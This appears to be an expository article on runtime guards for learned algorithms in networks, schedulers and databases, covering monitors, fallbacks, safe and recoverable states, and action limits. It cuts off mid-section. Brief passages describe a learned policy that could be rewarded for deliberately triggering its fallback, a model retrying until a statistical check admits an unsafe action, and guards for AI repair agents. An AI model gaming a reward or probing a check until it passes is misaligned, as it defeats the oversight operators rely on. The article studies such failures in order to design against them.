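# Runtime Safety Guards for Learned Algorithms in Networks, Servers and Databases

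## How learned algorithms run networks, servers and databases, and what a guard does

Computers that carry internet traffic, host programs or answer database queries make many small decisions without human involvement. A sender decides how fast to transmit, an operating system chooses which program runs next on each processor core, and a database chooses the order in which to read its tables. For decades programmers wrote the rules for these decisions by hand. More recently, researchers and some companies have used models trained on measurements to make some of these decisions. A *learned component* is the part of a system whose decisions come from such a model. A *guard* is everything engineers place around a learned component to limit the harm it can do when it is wrong, including hard limits on its actions and a simpler rule that can take over.

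Learned models are adopted because they perform better on average. But a good average can hide periods of poor performance, and a network or server has to keep working through those too.

### Congestion control

Data crosses the internet in packets, and the receiver returns short acknowledgements as they arrive. The sender does not know how much capacity the path has or how many other senders share it. If it sends too fast, packets queue at the bottleneck, the slowest link on the path, and the router there discards any that arrive when its memory is full. If it sends too slowly, some capacity goes unused. Congestion control is how a sender looks for a rate between the two. It works mainly by adjusting the *congestion window*, the amount of data the sender may have in the network before it must wait for acknowledgements. It detects congestion mainly from missing packets and from the round-trip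 time, which rises as the queue grows.

Cubic, the default method on Linux, Windows and Apple systems, relies chiefly on loss. Xu, Ha and colleagues, in *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks*, the internet standard of 2023, set out the rule. On a loss the sender stores the current window as W_max, cuts the window to 0.7 of that size, and then lets it grow along a cubic curve:

W(t) = C(t − K)³ + W_max

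Here t is the time in seconds since regrowth began, C is a constant (normally 0.4), and K is the time the curve needs to return to W_max. The window grows quickly at first, slows near W_max, the size at which the last loss occurred, and speeds up again if there is no new loss. For example, if a hypothetical sender has a window of 100 packets and a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, one loss cuts the window to 70. The window grows back to about 96 in 2.1 seconds, then takes another 2.1 seconds to reach 100.

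Packet loss is a crude measure of congestion. A router with little memory can drop packets while its link is mostly idle, and one with a lot of memory lets a long queue build before it drops any. According to the draft specification *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026), over a 100-millisecond round trip, Cubic, which relies on loss, can sustain at most 3 megabits per second with 1% loss, however fast the link. To hold 10 gigabits per second, it needs more than 40 seconds between losses. The specification's method, BBR, uses recent acknowledgements to estimate the bandwidth of the bottleneck and the round-trip time of the path when it is empty. The product of these estimates is the amount of data that fills the path without a queue, which is half a megabyte at 100 megabits per second and 40 milliseconds. BBR uses the estimates to control both its sending rate and its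 data in flight, and it tolerates up to 2% loss in a round trip while it probes for more bandwidth.

Both methods apply one fixed logic to every path, from a satellite link to a cable between two racks. A learned controller instead uses a trained function to set the window from measurements. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes designs that range from full to partial control by the model. In Aurora, a neural network takes a history of latency, throughput and loss and adjusts the sending rate directly. Orca keeps ordinary TCP logic for the packet-by-packet work and uses its model only to correct the window from time to time.

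### Scheduling

An operating system usually has more tasks ready to run than cores to run them on. The scheduler picks which task goes next, on which core, and for how long. *MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2026) traces how Linux has done this. From 2007 the default scheduler tracked how much processor time each task had received and ran the one with the least. Its successor, EEVDF, arrived in late 2023 and also gives each task a virtual deadline, so that a task that has fallen behind can interrupt others sooner. The paper attributes the slow pace of change, two default designs in some sixteen years, to the need for a default to be safe on every machine and for every kind of work.

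A general-purpose scheduling policy does not closely fit any particular workload. *Polymorph* (Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues, 2026) compared Linux's default policy with four alternatives on the same workloads. A policy that gave every task a long turn nearly doubled the output of heavy background computation. But when a PostgreSQL database shared cores with background work, the same policy raised the database's 99th-percentile latency (the time within which 99% of requests finish) from 18 milliseconds to 4.4 seconds. Another policy, which let newly woken tasks run ahead of those already waiting, cut the latency to 4.3 milliseconds but completed 41% less work than the default on the computation-heavy workload.

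A model can replace the fixed choice with one that adapts to the workload. Sysman and colleagues had an AI agent write a scheduler with adjustable parameters, which a small tuner then changed while programs ran. Across six workloads, the tuned scheduler beat Linux's default by a factor of 2.75 on average. Much of that gain came simply from replacing the default, since the best single fixed alternative reached a factor of 2.27.

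Scheduling also matters in cloud data centres, where customers rent virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical one) and seldom use all their cores at once. A cautious operator leaves the idle cores unused. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022), which surveys the management programs on servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, describes a learned alternative called SmartHarvest. It predicts a virtual machine's processor use over the next 25 milliseconds, lends out the cores that the customer will not need and returns them before the customer needs them again. If the forecast is too low, the customer has to wait.

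Hand-written policies also have obvious defects, even after decades of work. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* that an operating system may spend up to 500 milliseconds allocating one large block of memory, or leave cores idle while tasks are ready to run.

### Database tuning

A database query states which results the user wants but not how to get them. The database's query optimizer chooses a plan, which includes decisions such as which table to read first and how to match its rows with those of the next. It compares plans by estimating how much computing work each would take, and this estimate depends above all on how many rows each step will produce.

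Those row counts are often badly wrong. A standard shortcut treats conditions as independent. Suppose 10% of the cars in a table are Hondas and 2% are Accords. An optimizer that multiplies these percentages predicts that 0.2% of rows match both conditions. Every Accord is a Honda, so the true share is 2%, ten times the prediction. These errors compound as a query joins more tables. In *Still Asking*, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2025) look back on their tests of several database systems with 113 queries over a film database. Estimates for the larger intermediate results were routinely off by a factor of ten or more. In PostgreSQL 9.4, about a tenth of the queries failed to finish in a reasonable time because of such errors.

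Tuning goes beyond single queries to indexes and configuration settings. An index is a lookup structure that speeds up some reads but takes up storage and slows writes, so the right set of indexes depends on the whole mix of queries. Configuration settings, such as how much memory to use for caching, interact with each other and with the operating system. Sysman and colleagues count over 140 Linux performance settings that an administrator can change on a running machine. Engineers have traditionally set them by experiment and rule of thumb.

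In databases, models can estimate row counts, choose plans or search for good settings. The case for using them is weaker than the size of the errors would suggest. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (2025) found that PostgreSQL's hand-written cost formulas led to plans closer to optimal than learned cost models did. Leis and colleagues report that industry has not widely adopted learned methods, and that Microsoft saw only limited gains in production from a model that steers an existing optimizer.

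In *Query Optimization in the Wild*, Tian (2025), of Microsoft, contrasts replacing the optimizer with a model, a "heart transplant", with using a model to adjust the existing optimizer, a "pacemaker". The pacemaker is usually more feasible. SQL Server, for example, compares its estimated row counts with the actual ones after a query has run, and changes its assumption about independence the next time the same query runs. Tian also observes that optimizers once aimed always to find the best plan but now aim mainly to avoid really bad ones, which is also the aim of a guard.

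### Reinforcement learning, and why training may not carry over

Many of these models are trained by reinforcement learning, a method for problems in which each decision changes the conditions for the next. The model observes the state of the system, such as recent delays and losses, and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a number the designer defines, such as throughput minus a penalty for delay. Over many trials, a training algorithm adjusts the model so that actions that lead to high total reward become more likely. The result is a *policy*, a function from observations to actions. No one writes the policy's rules, and they are hard to work out afterwards if the policy is a neural network.

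The reward has to include everything the designer cares about, but it rarely does. Zhang and colleagues faced a similar problem with their system, which uses a language model to write schedulers. They warn that a generator meant only to cut one service's latency may do so by starving every other task on the machine. They therefore accepted a scheduler only if background work also kept a required share of its former speed.

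The other weakness lies in the training conditions. Designers cannot easily let an untrained model experiment on live traffic, so they train it with simulators, test networks or recordings. According to *CCA Reimagined* (2026), a study of language models as congestion controllers, earlier learned controllers often fail on unfamiliar networks for this reason. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, measured the effect over 404 hours of experiments. Astraea, a controller whose reward includes fairness, was trained on round trips of 10 to 140 milliseconds. Within that range, two Astraea senders shared a link almost evenly, but when both had round trips of 160 to 200 milliseconds, the sharing grew steadily less even. Sage learned from recordings of older methods, which did not include very small router buffers. When it competed with several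 Cubic senders on a link with such a buffer, its throughput ranged from equal to theirs to a hundred times as much.

A model does not automatically indicate when its inputs are unlike the data it was trained on. Wang and colleagues note that models often keep learning and predicting from data that violates their assumptions, and their outputs look the same as any others.

Hand-written rules can also perform poorly. Chen and colleagues trained an adversary to vary a link's bandwidth, within set bounds, to hurt each controller as much as possible. Orca's use of the available bandwidth fell by 12% and that of Canopy, a later learned design, by 7%. Among the hand-written methods, Cubic's fell by 19% and the worst performer's by 30%. Mazilu and colleagues found that learned controllers do poorly when conditions change, but the two groups ran different tests. Chen and colleagues held the link's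 delay at 10 milliseconds, started from network traces that Canopy's designers had used, and measured bandwidth use and queueing delay. Mazilu and colleagues also varied delay and buffer size, went past the training ranges, and made senders compete. A learned controller can probably be sturdier than Cubic in conditions that resemble its training and much worse in others. If so, engineers need to detect which case applies at a given moment.

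### The guard as a loop

The basic guard runs as a loop around the model. When the model proposes an action, a check compares it with limits that engineers set beforehand, then accepts it, trims it to fit or rejects it. The system carries out the accepted or trimmed action. A *monitor*, code that examines inputs, outputs or results while the system runs, reports when a stated condition fails. If the check rejects an action or the monitor reports a failure, the system switches to a *fallback*, a simpler rule or setting that engineers already trust.

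In a hypothetical example, a learned controller may set the congestion window anywhere between half and twice the size that Cubic would choose. Cubic would choose 100 packets and the model proposes 260, so the check reduces the window to 200. Over the next second, the monitor measures a round-trip time that stays above 80 milliseconds, exceeding the limit of 60, so the sender returns to Cubic for 30 seconds and then switches back to the model.

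Saxena and colleagues give two examples of conditions, both quite ordinary: a model that sorts storage requests into fast and slow must be right more than 90% of the time over a given period, and no task that is ready to run may wait more than 100 milliseconds. They admit that hand-written policies also break such conditions, but practitioners hold learned policies to a stricter standard, much as the public does with driverless cars.

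The loop is attractive because the argument for safety rests on the guard, so engineers can retrain or swap the model without making that argument again. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that a common way of building the check loses this advantage. The check in question is a statistical test that wrongly admits a given unsafe action with probability α. If the model can try again after each rejection, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k unsafe proposals gets through is 1 − (1 − α)^k. With α at 5%, this chance is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty, even if the model is not adversarial. The paper instead has the check compute the whole set of permissible actions in advance, with a bound on the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. The model then picks from the set, and the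 number of tries does not affect that bound.

### From aircraft to servers

The loop comes from Lui Sha's Simplex architecture. Sha's doctoral student Crenshaw (2008) dates its best-known statement to a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", but the design is older. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, explain that they first built it so that operators could upgrade control and radar software without stopping it. The usual protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. This made upgrades awkward, because a new version had no effect if it ran on only a minority of the machines, and brought the system down if it ran on the majority and had a bug.

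Sha later illustrated the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. An engineer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that has been proved correct. The fast program runs first, through an interface that lets it reorder items but not add, delete or alter them. A timer limits its running time, and a quick pass checks that its output is in order. If it exceeds the time limit or fails the check, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The final output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person did the sorting in its place.

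Physical control is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a single steering command is correct. Simplex therefore checks whether the command would leave the system in a state that the simple controller can still handle, and rejects it if not. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a new, elaborate controller for normal flight and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft should always fly within the range where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

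Guards for servers, networks and databases need a different design from those for aircraft, partly because the decisions they check come at very different speeds. LinnOS, a model that predicts slow responses from storage drives, acts on every request, which leaves microseconds for any check. SmartHarvest acts every 25 milliseconds, and an index may need hours of traffic before anyone can tell whether it helped. A check that takes a millisecond is therefore far too slow for LinnOS but a negligible delay for an index tuner.

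In software, however, the fallback usually exists already. An aircraft maker has to build and certify a second controller, whereas Linux ships with a scheduler and SQL Server can return to the last plan that worked well. Saxena and colleagues add that most operating-system policies depend on little history, so they can often resume at once. Engineers can use physics to calculate the states from which an aircraft will recover, but a formal model of a busy operating system is hard to build and only approximates the real one. Even a policy that comes with proofs therefore still needs monitoring.

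Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Most only cause delays, because a poor query plan still returns the right answer and a sender retransmits a lost packet. Enough delay amounts to an outage, but normal service can resume once the fallback takes over. A fallback can't undo a command that deletes data, so the guard has to block the command before it runs or keep a copy of the data.

To guard a learned component, engineers first specify which system states the operator will accept, so that checks have a standard to enforce. They then choose a fallback and limit the actions the model can take. Before release, they search for conditions that make the model fail and, where the mathematics allows, prove that certain failures cannot occur. They also need rules for taking control away from a running model, and a place to run those rules inside servers and operating-system kernels. They release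 the model to a small share of machines first, and they must be able to undo every change to a live database. Engineers can test this approach against past outages, including cases where the guard itself did the damage. Those outages are also relevant to AI agents that operate infrastructure through software tools, whose possible actions are far harder to list in advance than the sizes of a congestion window.

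## Stating what counts as a safe state

A guard can enforce a condition only if it is precise enough for a program to test. To write such a condition, engineers usually describe the system as a machine that moves in steps. Its *state* is a list of values at one moment, such as the length of each queue, the memory in use and the tasks waiting for a processor. At each step the learned component chooses an action, which determines the next state together with the effects of users, other programs and failing hardware. The *safe set* consists of the states that the operator has declared acceptable.

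### Four kinds of requirement

The simplest requirement is a hard invariant, a condition that must hold in every state. For instance, an operating system must never allocate memory that does not exist. A program can check an invariant at a single instant, often before an action runs. In the memory example, it refuses any request for more memory than is free.

Progress requirements are rules that something must eventually happen, such as every task that is ready to run getting a turn. No finite observation can prove that a system has broken such a rule, since a task that has waited for an hour may run in the next second. Computer scientists call requirements of this kind *liveness properties*. A requirement is a *safety property* if any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference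 with a delivery drone. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, while "the drone arrives within 30 minutes" is a safety property.

A monitor can therefore check progress if there is a deadline. Linux uses one for schedulers that users load into a running system. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* page, the kernel stops such a scheduler and returns all tasks to the default one if it detects stalled tasks. The Linux developer Tejun Heo explains that the kernel records when each task becomes ready to run, and a watchdog periodically looks for any task that has waited too long. The length of the deadline is a matter of judgement, and Heo (2025) caps it at 30 seconds in the kernel's source code. Saxena and colleagues propose a framework that compiles conditions of this kind into monitors inside the kernel.

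A *service-level objective* is a numerical target for service quality, such as answering 99% of requests within 50 milliseconds. Because the target allows some slow requests, a monitor has to count them over a window of time, and the result depends heavily on the window's length. If the window holds only 20 requests, one slow request lowers the share to 95%, which misses the target. If it covers 30 days of steady traffic, the service can fail completely for seven hours and still meet the target.

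*Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) deals with a similar problem in automated decisions, where the quantity to control is also a running average. It treats keeping the average within a range at all times as a safety property, and having it settle within a range in the long run as a liveness property. The method needs a burn-in period, because an average over very few cases means little. A monitor for a service-level objective needs one too, or the first slow request after a restart could trip it.

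Operators may also require that a new system do no worse than the old one, which they can check by running both at once. Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, suggest that a video company could continuously compare a learned policy with a fixed rule on the same network, and treat the situation as unsafe if the learned policy does much worse. This check also has to cover a window of time, because the company needs enough streams to tell a real difference from chance.

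The other way is to compare the system before and after each change. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, do this for a group of AI agents that repair failures in cloud services. They give each state s a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁ × (active alerts) + w₂ × (broken service agreements) + w₃ × (unhealthy machines)

The weights are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. A repair plan of up to 20 commands runs as a single transaction. The system records the starting state, runs the commands and keeps the result only if the severity is no higher than at the start. Otherwise it restores the starting state. In one example, moving work off a machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 partway through and then lowers it to 9, so the system keeps the change. In another, an upgrade with a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, so the system restores the starting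 state.

This check needs only two snapshots, but users still experience the temporary rise to 18. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the repair from that of a simultaneous change in traffic. Because the agents start with a system that has already failed, the system could stay broken indefinitely without violating the rule. Chen, Pan and colleagues treat eventual recovery as a separate liveness property, which the rule makes easier to achieve but does not guarantee.

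### Safe states and recoverable states

A state can be acceptable now and still lead to a lasting failure. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated server that handles 10 requests per second on average and receives 9.5. A client that gets no answer within 9 seconds sends its request again, up to three times. In one run, arrivals rose to 20 per second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5. The queue was still full 600 seconds later.

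A request that joins the queue behind 90 others waits about 9 seconds. By the time the server reaches it, the client has stopped waiting and sent a copy. The server then spends its time on abandoned requests, while the copies keep the queue long. In the model of Alvaro and colleagues, the tipping point above which queues tend to stay full rather than drain lies somewhere between 65 and 100 queued requests. Without retries, the queue would always drain, because the server handles requests slightly faster than they arrive.

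Suppose the operator of this server had declared any queue of up to 150 requests safe. With 120 requests waiting, the server would be in the safe set, but the queue would probably not shrink unless something changed. When Alvaro and colleagues cut arrivals to 8 per second, the queue drained quickly. So the system can leave this state if its fallback can turn requests away, but not if the fallback can only keep serving them. A *recoverable state* is one from which the fallback can keep the system in the safe set or bring it back there. A guard may act too late if it waits for the system to leave the safe set, so before each action it has to check, as Simplex does, that the next state will be recoverable.

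For small systems, a program can work out which states to avoid. Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate this with a drone that moves over a grid while the wind may push it off course. The program starts with a list of the unsafe states, in which the drone has hit a building. It then adds every state from which the wind can force the drone into a listed state, whatever the drone does, and repeats this step until there are no more states to add. In the added states, called *dangerous*, the drone has not crashed but can no longer be sure of avoiding a crash. The remaining states form the *winning region*. From each of them, the drone has at least one action that keeps it in the region whatever the wind does, and the guard permits only such actions.

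The winning region contains every state from which some strategy works. A simple fallback may work from fewer of them, so engineers need to repeat the calculation for their own fallback. The result also depends on the model, so if the model leaves out a building, the guard will not steer the drone around it. The best methods can handle models with billions of states, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that real applications may need far more.

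For a busy server, engineers therefore tend to pick something easy to measure and set the limit well before the point where the server could no longer recover. Mao and colleagues did this for a learned load balancer that distributed requests among ten simulated servers. If any queue grew beyond 100 requests, a fallback took over and sent each new request to the shortest queue. When the researchers suddenly changed the workload, the learned policy pushed queues past 100, but the fallback took over early enough to keep the longest queue below 300 and response times under 100 milliseconds. The fallback could not have prevented a backlog if total demand had exceeded what the ten servers could handle, because no way of distributing the requests would have drained the queues.

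Whether a server can recover from a state also depends on the order in which it handles requests. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a server that can process 35 requests per step and normally receives 30, with clients that retry every four steps. The server recovered from one surge in demand, but after another its backlog grew without limit even once demand had returned to normal. The usual remedy is to turn clients away, but the researchers found that the server could instead avoid the failure by handling original requests before retries, which needs no extra capacity. By the same logic, a learned scheduler that favoured retries could make a system less able to recover, even if it did well in normal conditions.

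Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database table, lead straight to an unrecoverable state, so the guard has to act before the command runs. STRATUS allows an agent to take an action only if the system has a way to undo it. For example, when an agent asks to delete a file, the system moves the file to a backup volume instead.

The proof that STRATUS never leaves a system worse off assumes that undoing a transaction restores the earlier state exactly. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard for data inside applications and for effects outside the system. For instance, restoring a server does not unsend an email. They also note that their permission rules may not catch every destructive command. A deletion can be reversed from a backup only while the backup exists.

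### A one-step rule for packet queues

*Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) sets out a rule of this kind for network devices. In its model, a device keeps a queue for each class of traffic, and the queues share an outgoing link. Time is divided into short ticks, which may last a millisecond. At each tick a *proposer*, which may be a learned model, suggests how much to send from each queue. A separate program, the *certified operator*, checks the suggestion and is the only one that can issue the actual instruction.

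The backlog of each queue changes from one tick to the next as follows:

q(t+1) = max(0, q(t) + A(t) − s(t))

Here q(t) is the backlog at the start of the tick, A(t) is the amount that arrives during it, and s(t) is the amount removed, whether the device sends it on or deliberately drops it. The safe set contains the states in which every queue is at or below its cap, Q. The operator does not know in advance how much will arrive, only an upper limit, Ā(t), so it plans for that much. The queue is sure to stay within its cap if q(t) + Ā(t) − s(t) is at most Q, which means:

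s(t) ≥ q(t) + Ā(t) − Q

The amount removed must be at least the backlog plus the largest possible arrivals minus the cap. The total sent from all the queues also cannot exceed the link's capacity.

If the proposal meets these conditions, the operator passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it looks for the permitted action with the smallest squared distance from the proposal, a step called *projection*. The operator reports CERTIFIED if a permitted action exists. Otherwise, it reports INFEASIBLE, takes a best-effort action and records by how much each queue misses its requirement. Two other statuses cover ticks when the operator lacks an arrival limit or a bound on the backlog.

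In this hypothetical example, two queues share a link that can send 600 kilobytes per tick. All amounts in the table are in kilobytes.

| Queue | Backlog | Largest arrivals | Cap | Must leave | Proposed | Corrected | Largest backlog afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 400 | 1,000 | 300 | 500 | 350 | 950 |
| B | 450 | 300 | 500 | 250 | 100 | 250 | 500 |

The proposal fits the link's capacity, but it could leave queue B with 650 kilobytes, over its cap of 500. The operator therefore raises B's share to 250. That leaves 350 for A, more than the 300 it needs.

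Now suppose B may receive 500 kilobytes instead of 300. Then 450 must leave B and 300 must leave A, a total of 750, but the link can send only 600. No safe action exists unless the device drops 150 kilobytes of traffic. If it is not allowed to drop any, the operator reports INFEASIBLE.

A CERTIFIED status covers only one tick. In the original example, A may hold 950 kilobytes and B 500 after the corrected action, both within their caps. If the largest arrivals then occur again, 350 kilobytes must leave A and 300 must leave B to stay within the caps, a total of 650 against a capacity of 600. Unless the operator can drop traffic, it has certified an action that led to a safe state but not a recoverable one. This can happen because up to 700 kilobytes may arrive per tick and only 600 can leave. The safety theorem of Bilal and colleagues therefore guarantees that queues stay within their caps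 over time only if the operator reports CERTIFIED at every tick.

A second rule in the same framework gives an earlier warning. Once a backlog reaches a threshold below the cap, the amount removed must exceed the largest possible arrivals by a fixed margin, so the queue has to shrink. If the thresholds in the example were 800 for A and 400 for B, more than 700 kilobytes would have to leave in the first tick. The operator would have reported INFEASIBLE immediately, while both queues were still below their caps. If the device can always satisfy this rule, the long-run average backlog is bounded.

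These guarantees rest on three assumptions, each of which can fail in practice:

- **Arrivals stay within the declared limit.** The limit may come from a contract with the sender or from recent traffic, for example the 99th percentile plus a margin. When more arrives than the limit allows, the operator records a breach, and the guarantee does not hold for that tick.
- **The bound on the backlog is correct.** Readings reach the operator late, so it takes the last one, adds the most that could have arrived since, and subtracts what has left. Suppose the reading of 900 for queue A is one tick old and 350 kilobytes have left since then. The bound is then 950, and 350 kilobytes must leave A instead of 300. Together with B's 250, that takes up the whole link.
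- **The device delivers the service that the operator orders.** Real schedulers send whole packets and can fall short of a target over a short period. The operator allows for this by assuming that the device delivers at least a certain fraction of each order. If that fraction is 90%, the operator must order about 333 kilobytes for A and 278 for B to be sure that 300 and 250 leave. The total of 611 exceeds the link's capacity, so even the original example becomes infeasible.

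The method extends to several devices, because traffic that leaves one device arrives at the next. Each operator gives the next an upper bound on what its device may send, and the next operator adds the bounds it receives to get its own arrival limit. This is straightforward if traffic flows in one direction, but if some of it can loop back, each limit partly depends on itself. The limits then settle on consistent values if any increase in one of them shrinks on its way around the loop.

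Bilal and colleagues tested the operator in a Python simulator with three proposers: one that divides the link in proportion to backlog, one that makes random proposals and one designed to starve a queue. The operator made little difference with the first two because their proposals were already close to acceptable. With the third, it reduced the longest delays and restored throughput. When readings and actions were late, it exceeded the queue limits less than a simpler method that trimmed proposals by a rule of thumb, as long as a permitted action existed. The check took 37 microseconds on average for 128 queues. For 512 queues it took 335 microseconds, a third of a one-millisecond tick.

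The researchers did not test a Linux scheduler or any network hardware. The simulator uses the same queue equation as the theorem, so the results mainly show that the operator works when its assumptions hold. The third assumption depends on how much of the ordered service a real device delivers within a millisecond, which is still unknown. The researchers also did not formally verify the software that turns an operator's settings into constraints and solves them.

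### What a definition can miss

A guard does not protect against harm that its definition of a safe state leaves out. The severity score in STRATUS counts alerts, broken agreements and unhealthy machines. If a repair silently corrupted data without affecting any of these, the score would stay the same and the system would keep the change. A command that switched off an alert would improve the score. If all three counts have equal weight, a repair that clears three minor alerts but disables one machine also counts as an improvement.

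Caps on backlog have a similar gap because they do not account for whose traffic is waiting. In one simulation by Bilal and colleagues, a poor proposer caused long delays for urgent traffic while bulk transfers did unusually well. The remedy was another requirement that reserves a minimum share of the link for urgent traffic.

Engineers often can't measure the condition they care about and have to use a proxy. For the load balancer of Mao and colleagues, the condition was that requests should not, in the long run, arrive faster than the servers could handle them. The system could not measure this directly, so the researchers used the length of the longest queue. Their learned policy also continued to train while the guard was active. At first the fallback performed better than the untrained policy, so training would have rewarded actions that quickly exceeded the queue limit and triggered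 the fallback. The researchers prevented this by adding a penalty for the time the fallback was in control.

Limits can also be too loose. Bilal and colleagues suggest capping a queue at roughly the link's capacity multiplied by the longest acceptable delay. For the server that Alvaro and colleagues simulated, 10 requests per second and a 9-second timeout give a cap of 90. At that length, retries already start to keep the queue full, so a useful cap would have to be lower.

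Limits on risk are harder to set than limits on queues. Könighofer and colleagues describe a guard that permits an action if the chance of failure over the next few steps, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards, is no higher than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10% and an action has a 10% chance of causing a failure. The guard permits this action at the first step because the system could choose only safe actions from then on, but it applies the same test at every later step. A policy that takes the risky action four times in a row therefore has a 34% chance of failure, although the guard permitted each step. A guard that counted the risks already taken would prevent this, but such guards are harder to compute and tend to be overcautious.

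A stricter threshold can reduce performance. In a simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, a guard that allowed no risk made a drone fly the long way around a building. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, the drone learned faster and earned higher rewards, but it crashed more often during training.

Finally, a system can fail even though each of its states looks acceptable. Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied an incident at a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept rising and falling. Each part of such a system may respond reasonably to its own inputs, but its response disturbs the other parts, so the system never settles. A limit on load or delay can miss this, so an operator would also need to limit changes over time, for example by capping the number of server starts and stops per hour.

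## Choosing a fallback and limiting what the model may change

When a guard rejects an action or switches a model off, a fallback has to make the decision instead. Engineers choose the fallback together with the *action envelope*, the fixed range of actions the model may choose from. If the model can only adjust a trusted rule, it usually leaves the system close to where the rule would have put it, so the rule can take over easily, but a model with full control may leave the system in a state the fallback wasn't designed to handle.

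Designers have four main ways to limit a model. The model can scale the output of a trusted rule, pick from a menu of acceptable options, or supply a forecast to a hand-written algorithm that makes the decision. Designers can also use machine learning only during development, to write a program that then runs without a model.

### Scaling a trusted rule

Orca, the congestion controller that corrects Cubic's window from time to time, scales a trusted rule. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, describe how it does this. At regular intervals, a neural network receives recent measurements such as throughput, loss rate and queueing delay, and outputs a number *a* between −1 and 1. The sender then sets its window as follows:

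window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window

If *a* is 0, Cubic's window is unchanged. A value of 0.5 doubles it, and −0.5 halves it. At the extremes, the model can quadruple the window or cut it to a quarter. The obvious fallback is to fix *a* at 0, which leaves plain Cubic, which has been running all along.

For example, a path might hold 100 packets in transit and another 100 in the router's buffer, for a total of 200. Cubic computes a window of 100, which fills the link without a queue. The envelope allows the model to output −1, which cuts the window to 25 and leaves three-quarters of the link's capacity unused. It also allows an output of 1, which raises the window to 400, twice what the path can hold. The router then discards packets, including some from other senders.

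A bounded action can therefore do a lot of harm, depending on the state of the network. On a path that holds 1,000 packets, a window of 400 would cause no loss. The harm also grows with time. Running at a quarter of full speed for one interval barely matters, but the model may make the same choice at every interval. Yang and colleagues recorded a run in which Cubic kept raising its window above 100 while Orca kept pulling it below 50. Orca's training reward doesn't protect other senders either, because it is throughput minus a penalty for loss, divided by delay, all measured for Orca's own traffic.

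The effect of the limit also depends on which window it is relative to. If Cubic tracks its own window separately from the model's, a factor of four limits how much the model can gain. On a path with a 100-millisecond round trip and 1% loss, where Cubic can sustain only 3 megabits per second, the model could reach about 12, however fast the link. If Cubic instead continues from the window that the model has just set, the changes can compound, so the limit hardly restricts what the model can do over several intervals. For example, two outputs of −1 in a row would cut 100 packets to 25 and then to about 6, unless Cubic had time to recover in between.

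Engineers can narrow the envelope, but then the model has less room to improve on Cubic. They can also make it depend on the state, such as by capping the window at an estimate of what the path can hold. In the example, this cap would rule out a window of 400 but still allow 200. The cap is only as accurate as the estimate, and a sender can't observe a path's capacity directly.

### Picking from a menu

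If engineers can list acceptable options in advance, they can let the model choose only among those. Some databases have a model choose from a short list of hints for the query optimizer. Google does something similar when it chooses which physical machine, or *host*, runs a customer's virtual machine.

*LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) explains how Google's cluster manager, Borg, makes this choice. Borg first removes every host that lacks the necessary resources or breaks a fixed rule. It then compares the remaining hosts using a ranked list of criteria, moving to the next criterion only to break a tie. One criterion is spreading work across machines that are unlikely to fail together. How tightly the virtual machines pack together ranks near the bottom.

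Packing virtual machines tightly leaves more hosts empty. Google can use an empty host for a very large virtual machine, install a security update on it without disrupting users, or put it in a low-power mode. But a host empties only when its last virtual machine exits, so a learned model predicts how long each one will run. An algorithm called NILAS then calculates how much longer a new virtual machine would keep each host occupied, and prefers the hosts where it would add the least time.

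NILAS ranks just above the packing score among Borg's criteria, so it can only break ties among hosts that are equally good on every higher-ranked criterion. A wrong prediction can waste space, but it cannot put a virtual machine on a host without enough memory. If the model fails, Borg can drop this criterion and use the packing score as before.

The restriction reduces the benefit only slightly. Ling and colleagues simulated 24 groups of hosts using seven weeks of recorded activity. NILAS raised the share of empty hosts by an average of 6.1 percentage points over Google's existing scheduler, while LAVA, a second algorithm that can override more of the scheduler's choices, raised it by 6.5. With perfect predictions and a higher rank, NILAS came close to the theoretical maximum, so its low rank accounts for some of the remaining gap to that maximum.

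Even when a model can choose only among safe options, its choices can add up to a poor result over time. If a virtual machine runs longer than predicted, NILAS raises its estimate of how long the host will stay occupied and places more long-lived virtual machines there. Some of those also overrun, and the host may never empty. Each placement was acceptable, and customers still get their service, but Google loses the use of an empty host.

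### Supplying only a prediction

When a model supplies only a forecast, mathematicians can sometimes prove how much harm a wrong forecast can do. The standard example is a skier who must decide whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how many days the trip will last. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, analyses a rule that uses a forecast to make this decision.

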